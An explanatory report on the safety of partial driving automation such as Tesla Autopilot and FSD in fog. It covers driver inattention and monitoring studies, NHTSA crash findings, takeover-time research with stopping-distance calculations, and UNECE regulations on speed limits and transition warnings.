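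| Group | Manual, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Manual, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 12.1 | 5.7 | 16.8 | 18.8 |
| B (10 drivers) | 12.8 | 7.4 | 9.6 | 24.7 |
| C (9 drivers) | 15.2 | 31.8 | 18.7 | 33.7 |

Drivers in groups A and B were at first less distracted with Pilot Assist than without it, but this reversed in the second fortnight. Group B's odds of distraction were then 3.3 times as high with the system as in manual driving (95 percent confidence interval 2.0 to 5.5). Group A's were 1.2 times as high, which could be chance. Group A's drivers also took both hands off the wheel for 6.2 percent of their time with the system, up from 0.5 percent, while group B's almost never did.

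These figures rest on very little driving. In the second fortnight, group B used Pilot Assist for about 36 minutes and group A for about an hour. Group C used it for nearly 26 hours over the four weeks, so its figures are steadier. In the first fortnight, group C's odds of being distracted were 2.3 times as high with Pilot Assist as in manual driving (1.1 to 4.6), though the later difference wasn't significant. But the researchers had emphasised the system's benefits when training group C, while the other groups had heard more about its limits. That might explain part of the gap between the groups, as might the software updates or how the researchers recruited the drivers.

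The average trip included only 13 minutes on the highway, so drivers were picking up phones and sandwiches well before the half-hour limit. Boredom from long monitoring therefore can't be the main reason. Drivers did this because they had found that they could do it without consequences.

*A multi-method approach to understanding drivers' experiences and behavior*, a catalogue summary of the AAA Foundation's study, also reports that new users on two Utah interstates paid more attention to the road in their first session with Level 2 than in manual driving. A study that tests people only once could therefore conclude that partial automation improves attention.

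More recent road data are scarce. *Predicting Multitasking in Manual and Automated Driving with Optimal Supervisory Control* (2025) used eye-tracking data from more than 100 Mercedes-Benz test cars, recorded in 2022 and 2023, to check a computer model of how long drivers look at things inside the car. The model overestimated how much automatic lane centring changed the length of these glances. Many of the trips were test drives or employees' commutes, so ordinary owners may behave differently.

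### What drivers did before Autopilot crashes

In 211 of the 467 Autopilot crashes NHTSA counted, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path. The agency examined 143 of these in detail, and for 109 it could work out how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard. In more than half of the 109, the hazard was visible for five seconds or longer, including 19 crashes in which it was visible for at least ten. It was visible for two to five seconds in 42 crashes and for less than two in 8.

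Few drivers used the time they had to react. NHTSA had data on the driver's response in 135 crashes. In 82 percent, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all, and in 78 percent the same was true of steering. These groups overlap, so between 60 and 78 percent of the drivers neither braked nor steered until the last second, if at all. In a fatal crash in Warrenton, Virginia, in July 2023, a Model Y travelling at highway speed hit the side of a lorry turning across its path. NHTSA concluded that an attentive driver would have seen the lorry in time to avoid it.

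The agency had noticed the same pattern earlier, in 16 crashes with emergency or road maintenance vehicles. According to a 2022 NHTSA summary, the scene was visible for eight seconds on average. In the 11 crashes with enough data, no driver took evasive action between five and two seconds before impact. Autopilot gave up control less than a second before impact on average, too late for the handoff to help.

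This is strong evidence that many of these drivers weren't supervising. It can't show how common that is, because crash records leave out drivers who braked in time. The figures cover only Autopilot, since NHTSA counted 75 crashes with FSD Beta separately. Most of these hazards were visible for longer than one in thick fog would be, so an equally inattentive driver in fog has even less chance of avoiding a crash.

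Tesla recalled the cars in December 2023. It conceded in its recall notice, quoted in NHTSA's *RQ24009 Open Resume*, that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". Digital Trends reports that Tesla nevertheless disagreed with NHTSA's analysis and described the recall as voluntary.

### How a car checks its driver

Driver monitoring is meant to catch inattention before it becomes dangerous. The older method uses a sensor in the steering system to measure torque, the twisting force on the wheel. If the sensor detects none for a while, the car displays a reminder, then sounds alarms, and may eventually slow down and lock the driver out of the partial automation.

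A torque sensor can't detect where the driver is looking, or a hand that rests on the wheel without turning it. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes 14 people who were new to Autopilot and drove just over 12,000 miles with it in a month. They triggered 3,858 warnings, and about half of the warnings came while the driver had at least one hand on the wheel.

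The drivers also learned how the reminders worked. They let the reminder appear, nudged the wheel and went back to what they were doing. From the first week to the fourth, initial reminders per 1,000 miles rose by 26 percent, while escalated warnings fell by 64 percent. Around the time of the alerts, drivers looked away from the road more often than before, so the drop in escalated warnings was not a sign that they were more attentive. NHTSA likewise found that drivers had crashed while meeting Autopilot's requirements for driver engagement.

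Newer systems point a camera at the driver. Software finds the eyes, or the head if the eyes aren't visible, estimates where the driver is looking and times how long they look away from the road. The simulator that Nkusi and colleagues used warned drivers who looked away for more than five seconds at once, or for a total of ten seconds within any thirty. Looking back at the road for a fifth of a second cancelled the first kind of warning, and looking back for two seconds cancelled the second. A driver could therefore look elsewhere for almost a third of the trip without a warning. At 65 mph, a car travels 145 metres in five seconds.

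Tesla's main driver monitor has been a cabin camera since 2024. Digital Trends reports that, according to the owner's manual, the camera does not work if something covers the lens, if the light is poor, or if sunglasses or a hat hide the driver's eyes. Drivers put on sunglasses in the same low sun that can blind the outside cameras, so the system could lose track of the road and the driver at the same time.

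Some drivers may even fall asleep. On 13 October 2026 a Tesla drove into a closed section of motorway in Fairfield, California, and seriously injured two police officers in a parked patrol car. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD on. Investigators haven't confirmed that FSD was active, and the car's data may show whether the driver monitor detected any sign of sleep.

Even a perfect gaze tracker would measure only where the eyes point. Near the end of the last drive in the Munich study, the system failed to respond to a construction barrier and gave no warning. Drivers could recognise the failure from a speed limit sign 50 metres before the barrier, which left about 5.8 seconds at the speed limit. Of the 22 drivers in the first group, 19 stepped in only after passing the sign, and 2 hit the barrier, although gaze monitoring had been active on every drive. The monitor also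 treated the whole windscreen as the road, so a driver looking at the sky would have counted as watching the road.

In fog, drivers who are watching the road may understand even less of what is happening on it. One may stare straight ahead at blank grey and still fully meet the monitoring system's criteria for attention. Another may see brake lights but wait for the car to slow down. The camera can't distinguish either driver from one who has understood the danger and is about to brake.

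### What Tesla tells its customers

When NHTSA closed the Autopilot investigation, it described a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do (The Washington Times, 2024). The agency also criticised the name, which suggests that the driver isn't in control. Other carmakers tend to use words such as "assist".

NHTSA is now asking similar questions about FSD. Its July 2026 letter lists 15 public statements by Tesla and Elon Musk. For each, it asks whether the statement matches what FSD is designed to do and what it has done, whether the statement implies more automation than the car has, and whether Tesla has corrected it or plans to.

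Some of the statements are about visibility. Tesla wrote on X that "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions", in reply to a driver's video filmed from inside the car in poor visibility. Musk wrote that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions" in reply to a post saying that it struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight. Other statements are about the driver's attention. Musk shared a video in which a driver makes espresso with FSD on, his legs crossed away from the pedals, and says he might even take a nap. When a user asked about texting with FSD on, Musk answered, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes".

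Tesla states in a website footnote that FSD requires active supervision and does not make the car autonomous. It also tells drivers in its manuals to keep their hands on the wheel and stay attentive at all times. Tanya Topka, who heads NHTSA's defects office, asked Tesla in 2025 whether it still stood by that instruction. She was concerned about a feature that seemed to encourage drowsy drivers to turn FSD on.

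Supervision is least useful in a whiteout, when the driver can't see the hazards either. A driver who believes Tesla's whiteout claim also has little reason to switch FSD off, even if Tesla could argue that the word "Supervised" makes the claim consistent with its instructions.

NHTSA hasn't linked any of these statements to a particular crash, and the evidence that marketing changes how drivers supervise is mostly indirect. The agency has asked Tesla how well customers' expectations of FSD in reduced visibility match what the system can do, and has requested any research behind the answer. Tesla hasn't published any survey of owners on this question.

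## The time available in fog and the time a takeover needs

Even a driver who is watching the road needs time to see an obstacle, decide what to do and slow the car. In fog, the time available can be calculated simply from the car's speed and the distance at which the obstacle becomes visible. Takeover experiments show roughly how much time drivers use. At motorway speed in thick fog, many drivers would not have enough time.

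### Stopping within the distance a driver can see

Suppose a stationary lorry comes into view at a sight distance S. During the response time t, which runs from that moment until the brakes take hold, the car keeps its speed v and covers a distance of vt. The brakes then slow it at a steady rate a. Braking takes v/a seconds at an average speed of v/2, so the car covers another v²/2a. The total stopping distance is

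d = vt + v²/2a

The car stops short of the lorry if d is less than S. Setting d equal to S gives v² + 2atv − 2aS = 0, and the positive solution of this equation is the highest speed that still allows a stop:

v = −at + √(a²t² + 2aS)

At 65 mph (29 m/s), a stationary lorry that appears 100 metres ahead is 3.4 seconds away. Hard braking on a dry road slows a car at about 7 m/s², so braking to a stop takes 60 metres. That leaves the driver 40 metres, or 1.4 seconds, to respond.

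| Response time | Distance to stop from 65 mph | Speed on reaching the lorry at 100 m | Highest speed that allows a stop in 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 s | 89 m | Stops in time | 69 mph (112 km/h) |
| 1.5 s | 104 m | 17 mph (27 km/h) | 63 mph (102 km/h) |
| 2.0 s | 118 m | 36 mph (58 km/h) | 58 mph (93 km/h) |
| 2.5 s | 133 m | 48 mph (77 km/h) | 53 mph (86 km/h) |
| 3.0 s | 147 m | 58 mph (93 km/h) | 49 mph (79 km/h) |

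A driver who responds in 1.5 seconds would need only another 4 metres to stop, and hits the lorry at a speed that people in a modern car would probably survive. If the driver takes 3 seconds to respond, the car has hardly begun to slow down when it hits the lorry.

These figures assume a straight, level road, a stationary obstacle and full braking from the moment the response ends. Fog often leaves the road damp. If that limits braking to 5 m/s², the car needs 128 metres to stop after a 1.5-second response. The highest speed falls to 56 mph for a 1.5-second response and 45 mph for a 3-second response.

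Sight distance can also be shorter than the visibility distance. When the visibility distance is 100 metres, a grey car with no lights on might appear at only 60 metres. Even on a dry road, a driver could then stop in time from at most 45 mph with a 1.5-second response, or 33 mph with a 3-second one.

A moving vehicle is much easier to avoid. If the lorry is travelling at a steady 30 mph, only the difference in speed matters, and a driver who takes 3 seconds to respond needs a gap of about 64 metres. Swerving round a stationary lorry saves little distance. Even accelerating sideways at a hard 4 m/s², a car takes nearly two seconds to move across 3.5 metres, and at 65 mph it travels 54 metres in that time. In fog, the driver also can't see far enough to know whether the next lane is free.

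### Why a human driver gets no head start

In clear weather, an attentive driver can often see a hazard well before the car has to react to it. Fog removes most of that advantage because it limits the driver's view as well as the cameras'. If the system detects the lorry at 100 metres and requests a takeover immediately, the driver has at most 3.4 seconds.

An alert about the fog itself can come much earlier, but it only adds time if the driver uses it to slow down. A driver who puts both hands on the wheel but stays at 65 mph will probably respond faster, but the lorry will still appear 3.4 seconds away. At 45 mph, it would appear 5 seconds away, and the car would need only 29 metres to brake.

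The same calculation works for dust, with a much shorter sight distance. If a driver can see only 20 metres inside a cloud, the highest speed that allows a stop after a 1.5-second response is 21 mph. Slowing from 65 to 21 mph at a moderate 3 m/s² takes about 126 metres, plus 44 metres for the response, so the driver needs to start responding about 170 metres before the cloud. That is possible if the cloud is visible from a distance, but glare can appear round a bend without warning.

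The crash at the Ohio railway crossing shows that having enough time doesn't guarantee a stop. The driver was travelling at about 60 mph and had at least five seconds available. By the formula, the driver could have waited 3.1 seconds before braking hard on a dry road, or 2.3 seconds on a damp one, and still stopped in time.

### What takeover experiments measure

Most researchers time a takeover from the request, or from the appearance of the hazard, to the driver's first deliberate input. They commonly count an input as deliberate when the driver turns the steering wheel more than 2 degrees or presses the brake pedal more than 10 percent of the way down. A driver who has pressed the pedal 10 percent isn't braking fully yet, so the response time in the formula is somewhat longer than the takeover time in these studies.

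Researchers judge the quality of the manoeuvre separately, using measures such as the hardest braking, the sideways acceleration and the minimum time to collision. Time to collision is the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A third group of measures covers how long the driver takes to drive steadily after taking over. A driver can do well on one measure and badly on another, for example by braking within a second but swerving into another lane without looking.

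### How long drivers take to respond

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) is the main summary of takeover times. It combines 129 studies, with 4,556 participants in total, which reported 520 average takeover times for different groups and conditions. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds.

The mean takeover time was 2.14 seconds at Level 2 and 2.80 seconds at Level 3 and above. Level 2 drivers are supposed to be watching the road, which should make them faster, but the experiments also differed in urgency and in what the drivers were doing. In a statistical model that allowed for several of these differences, the estimated time was 2.15 seconds for a typical Level 3 takeover and 1.62 seconds for the same takeover at Level 2. Only 62 of the 520 averages came from Level 2.

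To isolate the effect of each condition, Zhang and colleagues also compared pairs of conditions within the same experiment.

| Change in conditions | Average change in mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| A longer time budget instead of a shorter one | 1.35 s slower |
| Holding a device instead of having free hands | 1.33 s slower |
| Eyes closed instead of alert with no other task* | 1.19 s slower |
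| Other traffic instead of none* | 0.49 s slower |
| The second takeover instead of the first | 1.00 s faster |
| A takeover request instead of none | 0.58 s faster |
| A request the driver could anticipate* | 0.54 s faster |
| A request with sound or vibration instead of a visual one only* | 1.41 s faster |

*Five or fewer studies.

At 65 mph, a car covers 41 metres in 1.41 seconds. That difference is relevant to Tesla's decision to remove the chime from its "FSD Degraded" alert, but it doesn't show how much the change slowed Tesla's customers. Many drivers in these experiments were busy with another task, and the signals told them to take over, whereas Tesla's alert is about the system's performance.

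In experiments that tested drivers both with and without a takeover request, the request made them faster. Across all the studies, the average takeover time was longer with a request (2.75 seconds) than without one (2.40 seconds), but the studies without a request more often involved Level 2 driving, and their situations tended to be slightly more urgent. The comparison within experiments is therefore the better guide to how much a silent failure delays the driver.

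Most of the drivers had their hands off the wheel and their feet off the pedals. Zhang and colleagues excluded studies that required at least one hand on the wheel, so drivers who keep their hands on the wheel, as Tesla instructs, might respond faster than these averages. The averages also leave out people who never responded, so they make drivers as a whole look quicker than they were.

### Takeovers in fog

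Peng, Chen and Chen (2022), in *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk*, tested takeovers in fog and in clear air. Thirty drivers sat in a simulator of a Level 3 car following another vehicle at 80 km/h (50 mph), with a gap of two, three or four seconds. They watched videos on a tablet until a voice told them to take over. The car ahead then either kept its speed or braked at 2 or 4 m/s². Each driver went through every combination in clear air and in fog with 140 metres of visibility, for a total of 18 takeovers per person and 540 in all.

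Drivers had to press a button to switch to manual driving, which took 3.12 seconds on average. They then took another 3.89 seconds to press a pedal or turn the wheel. The total of about 7 seconds is much longer than the average in the meta-analysis, partly because of the button and partly because a third of the takeovers weren't urgent. Cars that hand over control as soon as the driver brakes don't require the button press.

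Fog had no significant effect on either time. The second stage took 3.71 seconds in fog and 4.07 in clear air, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Peng and colleagues explain that drivers could see the car ahead and its brake lights throughout, because even the four-second gap was only 89 metres at 80 km/h, within the 140 metres of visibility.

The experiment therefore shows that moderate fog need not slow a driver's response to a hazard that is already visible. It doesn't test the more dangerous case, in which a stationary vehicle emerges from the fog with little time left to respond. All the drivers drove at the same speed in fog as in clear air, though a careful driver would respond to fog mainly by slowing down.

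Takeover risk depended strongly on the gap to the car ahead and how hard that car braked. The second stage fell from 5.29 seconds when the car ahead kept its speed to 2.72 seconds when it braked hardest. Even so, the odds of a high-risk takeover were 2.8 times as high with hard braking as with gentler braking. The researchers counted a takeover as high-risk if the time to collision fell below 1.5 seconds. More than half of the 360 takeovers behind a braking car were high-risk, and twelve ended in a collision. A four-second gap cut the odds of high risk by about 80 percent compared with a two-second gap.

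Peng and colleagues found that when the car ahead braked gently and the gap was three or four seconds, more drivers responded by accelerating in fog than in clear air. They suggest that fog made the drivers misjudge the gap, but the effect of fog on the choice of response narrowly missed statistical significance.

Peng and colleagues found that earlier studies of takeovers in fog disagreed. *A Review of Methods for Predicting Driver Take-Over Time* points out that bad weather can impair both the driver and the system's ability to recognise its surroundings, so the weather that makes a takeover necessary can also make it harder. *Your Interface, Your Control* (2025), a simulator study of takeover requests, lists fog, rain and snow among the conditions that future experiments should test.

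None of these experiments tested Level 2 drivers in fog with a system that failed without asking them to take over. The closest evidence comes from the Munich simulator study, in which the system failed without warning at a construction barrier. Drivers in that study had 5.8 seconds to respond, but it didn't test fog, which could leave a driver much less time at motorway speed.

### From the first input to steady control

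*Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Gruden, Tomažič and Jakus, 2024) examines what happens after the driver's first input. It combines two simulator experiments in which 58 drivers made 704 takeovers on a city route. The drivers played a puzzle game on a smartphone until the car sounded a tone and displayed a countdown, five seconds before the automation became unavailable.

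The researchers divided the first seconds after each takeover into short periods and treated a measure as stable once it no longer differed from its values in later periods. Drivers' eyes settled on the road after about two seconds. Steering took about eight seconds to settle, and speed took eight to ten. Skin conductance, a sign of stress, still hadn't settled when measurement ended, roughly 12 to 17 seconds after the takeover.

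These times start when the driver takes over, so they exclude the time the driver needs to respond to the request. Gruden and colleagues note that drivers took longer to steady the car than the six seconds of warning typical of such studies. A driver could therefore reach the obstacle before driving normally again.

Some of the unsteadiness may have come from the route. The car handed over control before pedestrian crossings, a school, a complicated junction where the driver had to change lanes, and a parking space. Even a driver who had been in control all along would need to change speed or steering at these places. Braking in a straight line is also easier than returning to normal driving, so a driver in fog doesn't need eight seconds of steady steering before an emergency stop. The result matters more if the driver has to swerve, or if a second hazard follows the first.

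The measured takeover time also depends heavily on how researchers define stability. Gruden and colleagues cite experiments by Kim and colleagues in which drivers said "stable" when they felt fully in control. The average times in three studies were 11.5, 22.7 and 28.7 seconds.

Recordings from real roads show how a conflict can continue after the driver takes over. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) draws on 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers of Level 2 cars. About two-thirds involved the carmaker's own system and the rest openpilot, driver-assistance software that owners can add to a car. The analysis covers 6,206 takeovers in which the driver was staying in lane or following another car, and excludes planned turns, lane changes and stops at lights.

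In 65.6 percent of the cases where drivers braked or steered, they began before the system disengaged, usually by only a fraction of a second. In 2,031 cases, the car was still gaining on the vehicle ahead when the system disengaged. In 78.5 percent of these, the lowest time to collision was shorter in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. Conflicts took a median of 2.1 seconds to resolve.

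A driver can be braking hard enough to avoid a crash while the time to collision is still falling. To stop just short of a stationary obstacle at distance s, a driver approaching at speed c has to brake at c²/(2s). The time to collision starts to rise only when the braking exceeds c²/s, which is twice as hard.

The recordings cast doubt on the assumption that drivers brake fully at once. Wang and Zhou reviewed 323 cases in which a car was rapidly approaching the vehicle ahead. In the first three seconds, the median peak deceleration was 3.3 m/s², and only 17 percent of drivers exceeded 5 m/s². Many probably didn't need to brake harder. But if a driver who first sees a lorry at 100 metres starts by braking this gently, the car will need more distance to stop than the stopping table gives.

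The dataset can't show how long drivers took to notice a hazard, because its clips are centred on the moment the system disengaged. It also contains only takeovers that happened, and the published analysis doesn't separate fog from clear weather.

### Why a quick takeover can be a poor one

Drivers tend to respond faster when they have less time. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier review by Eriksson and Stanton, in which time budgets of 3, 4, 6 and 7 seconds corresponded to average takeover times of 1.14, 2.05, 2.69 and 3.04 seconds. Drivers with a longer budget check their mirrors, adjust their posture and work out what is happening before they act, but they skip some of this when time is short.

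The steps drivers skip to take over quickly can matter more than the time they save. Zhang and colleagues found several studies in which drivers with little time to take over or a heavy mental workload responded quickly but hazardously, with severe braking or steering. Gruden and colleagues cite an experiment by Sanghavi and colleagues in which drivers reacted fastest with three seconds of warning but most safely with seven. In other research by Gruden's group, some drivers pressed the brake but did nothing more to prevent a collision.

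A low average takeover time may only show that the test was urgent. Even if every response were good, that average would be the wrong time budget, because crashes happen when drivers respond more slowly than average.

In the 100-metre example, a driver at 65 mph has to start braking within 1.37 seconds to stop in time. A driver who took 1.14 seconds, the average in the three-second tests, would stop about 7 metres short of the lorry. But if individual times have a standard deviation of 35 percent of the mean and follow a log-normal distribution, a common shape for response times with a long tail of slow ones, about a quarter of drivers would take longer than 1.37 seconds and hit the lorry. If the mean were 2.14 seconds, the average for Level 2, only about one driver in eight would stop in time.

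The 35 percent is an assumption, but it lies between two examples in the meta-analysis. Drivers braking for a red stop sign took 0.87 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.24 seconds, or 28 percent of the mean. Drivers responding to a 60-second countdown took 19.8 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 9.3 seconds, or 47 percent of the mean. Across the studies that reported both the mean and the standard deviation, groups with slower averages also tended to have a wider spread.

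*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles. It defines the time budget as the takeover time plus a buffer in which the driver can complete the manoeuvre. In the studies that recommended a budget, the takeover time averaged 2.65 seconds and the buffer averaged 6.00 seconds.

Together these come to 8.65 seconds, in which a car at 65 mph would cover 251 metres. To have that long before reaching an obstacle that appears 100 metres ahead, it would have to travel at only 26 mph. This is much slower than the 49 mph that allows a stop after a 3-second response, because the recommended budgets often aim at comfortable takeovers and allow for lane changes in traffic. A driver who only needs to brake can manage with less time. But a system designed to hand over comfortably in eight or nine seconds can't do so in thick fog at motorway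 speed unless it detects the hazard well beyond the driver's view.

Liang and colleagues describe an inverted U, in which takeover outcomes improve as the time budget grows and then worsen if it becomes unnecessarily long. Drivers may take a very early request for a false alarm, especially if they can't see any reason for it, which is often the case in fog.

### How fog changes the sense of speed

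Keeping to a safe speed in fog also depends on whether drivers can tell how fast they are going. In *Foggy perception slows us down*, Pretto, Bresciani and colleagues (2012) simulated fog more realistically than earlier studies and found that it made people overestimate their speed. Researchers had previously thought that fog made people underestimate it, because moving patterns on a screen seem slower at low contrast.

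Earlier experiments lowered contrast equally across the whole scene, but real fog hides distant objects more than near ones. In the first experiment by Pretto and colleagues, 12 experienced drivers watched pairs of moving road scenes and judged which was faster. On average, a scene in severe fog moving at 41.7 km/h seemed as fast as a clear one at 65 km/h.

Ten other drivers then learned to hold set speeds in a simulator and tried to reproduce them without a speedometer. They averaged 85.1 km/h in clear air, 77.3 in moderate fog and 70.9 in severe fog. When the researchers reduced contrast equally at all distances, the drivers sped up instead, to as much as 101.3 km/h.

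Pretto and colleagues think the explanation is where the contrast remains. In fog, the road beside the car stays fairly clear at the edge of the driver's view, where things seem to move fast, while the slower-moving centre fades. They tested this with an artificial "anti-fog" that hid near objects more than distant ones. Drivers averaged 67.9 km/h in clear air and 104.4 km/h in anti-fog. Culham (2012), in *New ideas on how drivers perceive speed emerge from the fog*, finds this explanation plausible but says that the brain might instead be responding to contrast at different distances. Further experiments would be needed to distinguish the two explanations.

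The illusion could help a driver in manual control. The slowing from 85.1 to 70.9 km/h is a 17 percent reduction. The same reduction from 65 mph would bring a car down to 54 mph. With a 1.5-second response time, it would then stop in 78 metres instead of 104, which would avoid the crash in the 100-metre example.

Partial automation can take this protection away. The driver may still feel that the car is going too fast, but the system holds the set speed until either the system or the driver changes it, and the driver has to intervene deliberately. A driver with a foot on the accelerator may ease off without thinking. No experiment here tested this difference, but it follows from how the two kinds of driving work.

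Glare may have the opposite effect, because its veil lowers contrast equally at every distance, much like the reduction that made drivers speed up in Pretto and colleagues' experiment. They compare that reduction to looking through a dirty or fogged windscreen. A driver taking over in low sun might therefore underestimate the car's speed, but the experiment didn't test glare, which is also bright and comes from one direction.

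Drivers may well slow down in fog, as they did in the simulator, and still go too fast for the distance they can see. The simulation had no other traffic, landmarks or speedometer, so the slowing there doesn't show that people drive safely in real fog. *The foggy effect of egocentric distance in a nonverbal paradigm* reports that excessive speed and short following gaps are both more common in fog, and that people overestimate distances in it. A driver who thinks a stopped car is farther away than it is may brake too gently at first.

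### How far the results apply to a Level 2 car in fog

Participants in takeover experiments usually know that a takeover is coming, whereas a driver on a real motorway may go months without an emergency. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) describes a typical procedure in a simulator at Delft. Drivers were briefed on the system's limits, practised for ten minutes, and then went through nine takeovers. Each request came 30 to 60 seconds after the automation started and seven seconds before a collision would have occurred.

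Schömig, Wiedemann and colleagues (2022), in *PADA-AD Test*, describe a standard test with 12 takeover requests in about 15 minutes. The car drives itself at 100 km/h (62 mph) for about 45 seconds, then issues a request as a row of safety beacons appears 221 metres ahead. The driver has eight seconds and a clear view of the problem. In fog with a sight distance of 100 metres, the beacons would appear only 3.6 seconds before the car reached them, so the driver would spend more than half of the eight seconds unable to see the reason for the request.

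Repeated trials are useful for their purpose, comparing two warning designs, but less useful for predicting how a driver will respond to a first emergency. The meta-analysis found that people were a full second slower on the first takeover than on the second. At 65 mph, a car travels 29 metres in that time.

The effect of using a simulator is harder to judge. *Your Interface, Your Control* warns that reaction times may be shorter in simulators than on real roads, where people drive for longer and rarely need to intervene. But participants could be slower to act because a simulated crash hurts nobody. *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021) found shorter takeover times in more realistic simulators, but simulator quality made no significant difference in Zhang and colleagues' statistical model. Nearly all of the 129 studies in the meta-analysis used simulators,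 and only five used a real car.

Liang and colleagues also mention 1,143 real takeovers reported by four car manufacturers, with an average takeover time of 1.14 seconds. Trained test drivers probably made most of them, in which case the average is little help in estimating how long an owner who has stopped paying attention would need.

Level 2 drivers are supposed to watch the road. Those who do have an advantage over most participants in these studies, because they don't have to put down a tablet or look up from a game before they respond. In fog, such a driver might well brake within 1.5 seconds of seeing a lorry. But Level 2 drivers may get no takeover request, and some will be looking at a phone anyway. Even attentive drivers may act up to about a second later than they would in manual driving, as in the Leeds simulator.

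The effect a particular aid had on takeovers in these experiments is therefore more likely to hold on the road than the exact times they recorded. A better test for fog would use a Level 2 system on a long, uneventful drive and give no takeover request. A stationary queue of traffic would appear at the limit of visibility, and the researchers would count only each driver's first encounter, including drivers who never braked.

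## Designs and rules that depend less on a sudden takeover

Designers can avoid relying on a driver's last-second response by making the car slow down early or by preventing automated driving in fog. They can also make the car brake or stop when the driver doesn't act. Two United Nations regulations require some of these measures, while the United States relies mostly on investigating defects after cars are on the road.

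### Matching speed to what the sensors can see

The most direct remedy is to limit the car's speed so that it can stop within its sensors' range. Fog shortens that range, but the car can still avoid hitting an obstacle that first appears at the edge of it if the system or the driver brakes promptly.

The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), whose vehicle regulations dozens of countries apply, makes this compulsory in *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) for Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways and similar roads. The manufacturer declares how far ahead the system can reliably recognise a target, and a testing body checks the figure. The first two columns below come from the regulation. The third is the time left for the system to respond if the car then brakes at 5 m/s², the rate assumed in the regulation.

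| Highest speed the maker may declare | Minimum forward detection range | Time left to respond |
|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h (37 mph) | 46 m | 1.1 s |
| 80 km/h (50 mph) | 60 m | 0.5 s |
| 100 km/h (62 mph) | 90 m | 0.5 s |
| 110 km/h (68 mph) | 110 m | 0.5 s |
| 130 km/h (81 mph) | 150 m | 0.5 s |

These figures are for good conditions. When fog shortens the sensors' range or a wet road reduces braking grip, the system has to lower its maximum speed so that it can still stop behind a stationary vehicle.

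A detection range of 100 metres corresponds, by interpolation, to 105 km/h (65 mph) if the response takes half a second, which is enough time for a computer but not for a person. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to respond can't stop from that speed in 100 metres with the same braking, so a Level 2 car that depends on its driver would need a lower speed limit.

The limit also works only if the car can measure how far its sensors detect. UNECE requires Level 3 systems to check their detection range continuously, for example by confirming that they have detected at least one object at the declared distance since the car started. Such a check would reveal a misaligned sensor, but it is less useful if the car enters a fog bank an hour later, especially on an empty road with nothing far ahead to detect.

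The case for this remedy rests on the physics of stopping, since no crash statistics compare cars with and without it in fog. Its drawbacks are a slower journey and some risk of being hit from behind if other drivers keep going at 65 mph. That risk is fairly small if the car slows only moderately. A driver who comes up behind a car doing 45 mph and responds in 1.5 seconds needs a gap of about 20 metres to slow to its speed.

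Level 2 systems have a separate regulation, UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), with different speed rules. The system's maximum speed comes from the driver's setting or the road's speed limit. The car must slow for bends and aim to avoid any collision risk it detects, but the speed rules set no limit based on how far the sensors can currently see.

Tesla's recent software notes are too general to show whether FSD slows properly in fog. Tessie's *Version 2026.27.6* (2026), which reproduces the notes for an update released in September, credits a change in training with "improvements in a wide variety of driving scenarios".

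### Refusing to drive in fog, and warning early

A system can also be designed not to switch on in fog. This removes the handoff, because the driver is already driving and can see the fog. It also preserves the driver's tendency to slow down, which a car holding a set speed would override.

Under Regulation 157, a system may switch on only if the weather and road allow it to operate. Those conditions can be narrow. Honda's Traffic Jam Pilot, the first Level 3 system on sale, was designed for slow traffic on expressways, and Honda began leasing it in Japan in 2021, in about 100 Legend saloons. Its operating conditions excluded heavy rain, snow, thick fog and strong backlight that would stop it from recognising nearby vehicles or the road.

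UNECE sets a weaker condition for Level 2 systems, which may not become active if they have detected that they are outside their limits. A system that fails to recognise fog can therefore switch on in it without breaking this rule. Even if a system reliably blocks activation in fog, this helps only at the start of a trip or after the driver has taken over. If fog appears while the system is active, the system still has to warn the driver.

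Regulation 157 sets out the stages of that warning, called a transition demand. The car must display it and add a sound or vibration. Any video or other entertainment on the car's screens must stop at once. Within four seconds, the demand must become more insistent and include vibration. If the driver still doesn't respond, the car begins a minimal risk manoeuvre, but no sooner than ten seconds after the demand began. The system keeps driving in the meantime and may slow down.

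The driver isn't guaranteed those ten seconds. For a planned event such as a motorway exit, the demand must come early enough for the car to stop before reaching it. UNECE classes bad weather as an unplanned event, for which the demand only has to come "upon detection". If the system recognises the fog three seconds before reaching a stationary lorry, the driver has at most three seconds to respond, so the system has to avoid the lorry itself. The rule on speed therefore matters more here than the rule on warnings.

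For Level 2, Regulation 171 requires a warning "with appropriate lead time" when the system detects that it is approaching a limit, and does not specify a number of seconds. This allows the lead time to vary with the kind of limit, but makes it hard to say when a fog warning comes too late.

Sound and vibration shorten takeover times in experiments, which is some evidence for staged alerts. The main drawback of staged alerts is false alarms, which teach drivers to ignore them. Slowing the car in the first stage can reduce this harm. A car that slows from 65 to 45 mph at 1 m/s² takes 9 seconds and 220 metres. The driver gains time even without reading the message, and a false alarm delays the trip by only a few seconds.

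### Keeping the driver steering and watching

In shared control, the system applies some of the steering force while the driver keeps both hands on the wheel and can correct the car without switching the system off. Regulation 171 permits this at Level 2 and limits the force needed to override the steering to 50 newtons, roughly what it takes to lift 5 kilograms.

The Leeds simulator results and IIHS's survey of owners both suggest that shared control keeps drivers more ready to act, but neither study tested fog. It also requires the driver to keep doing physical work, which removes some of the comfort people pay for.

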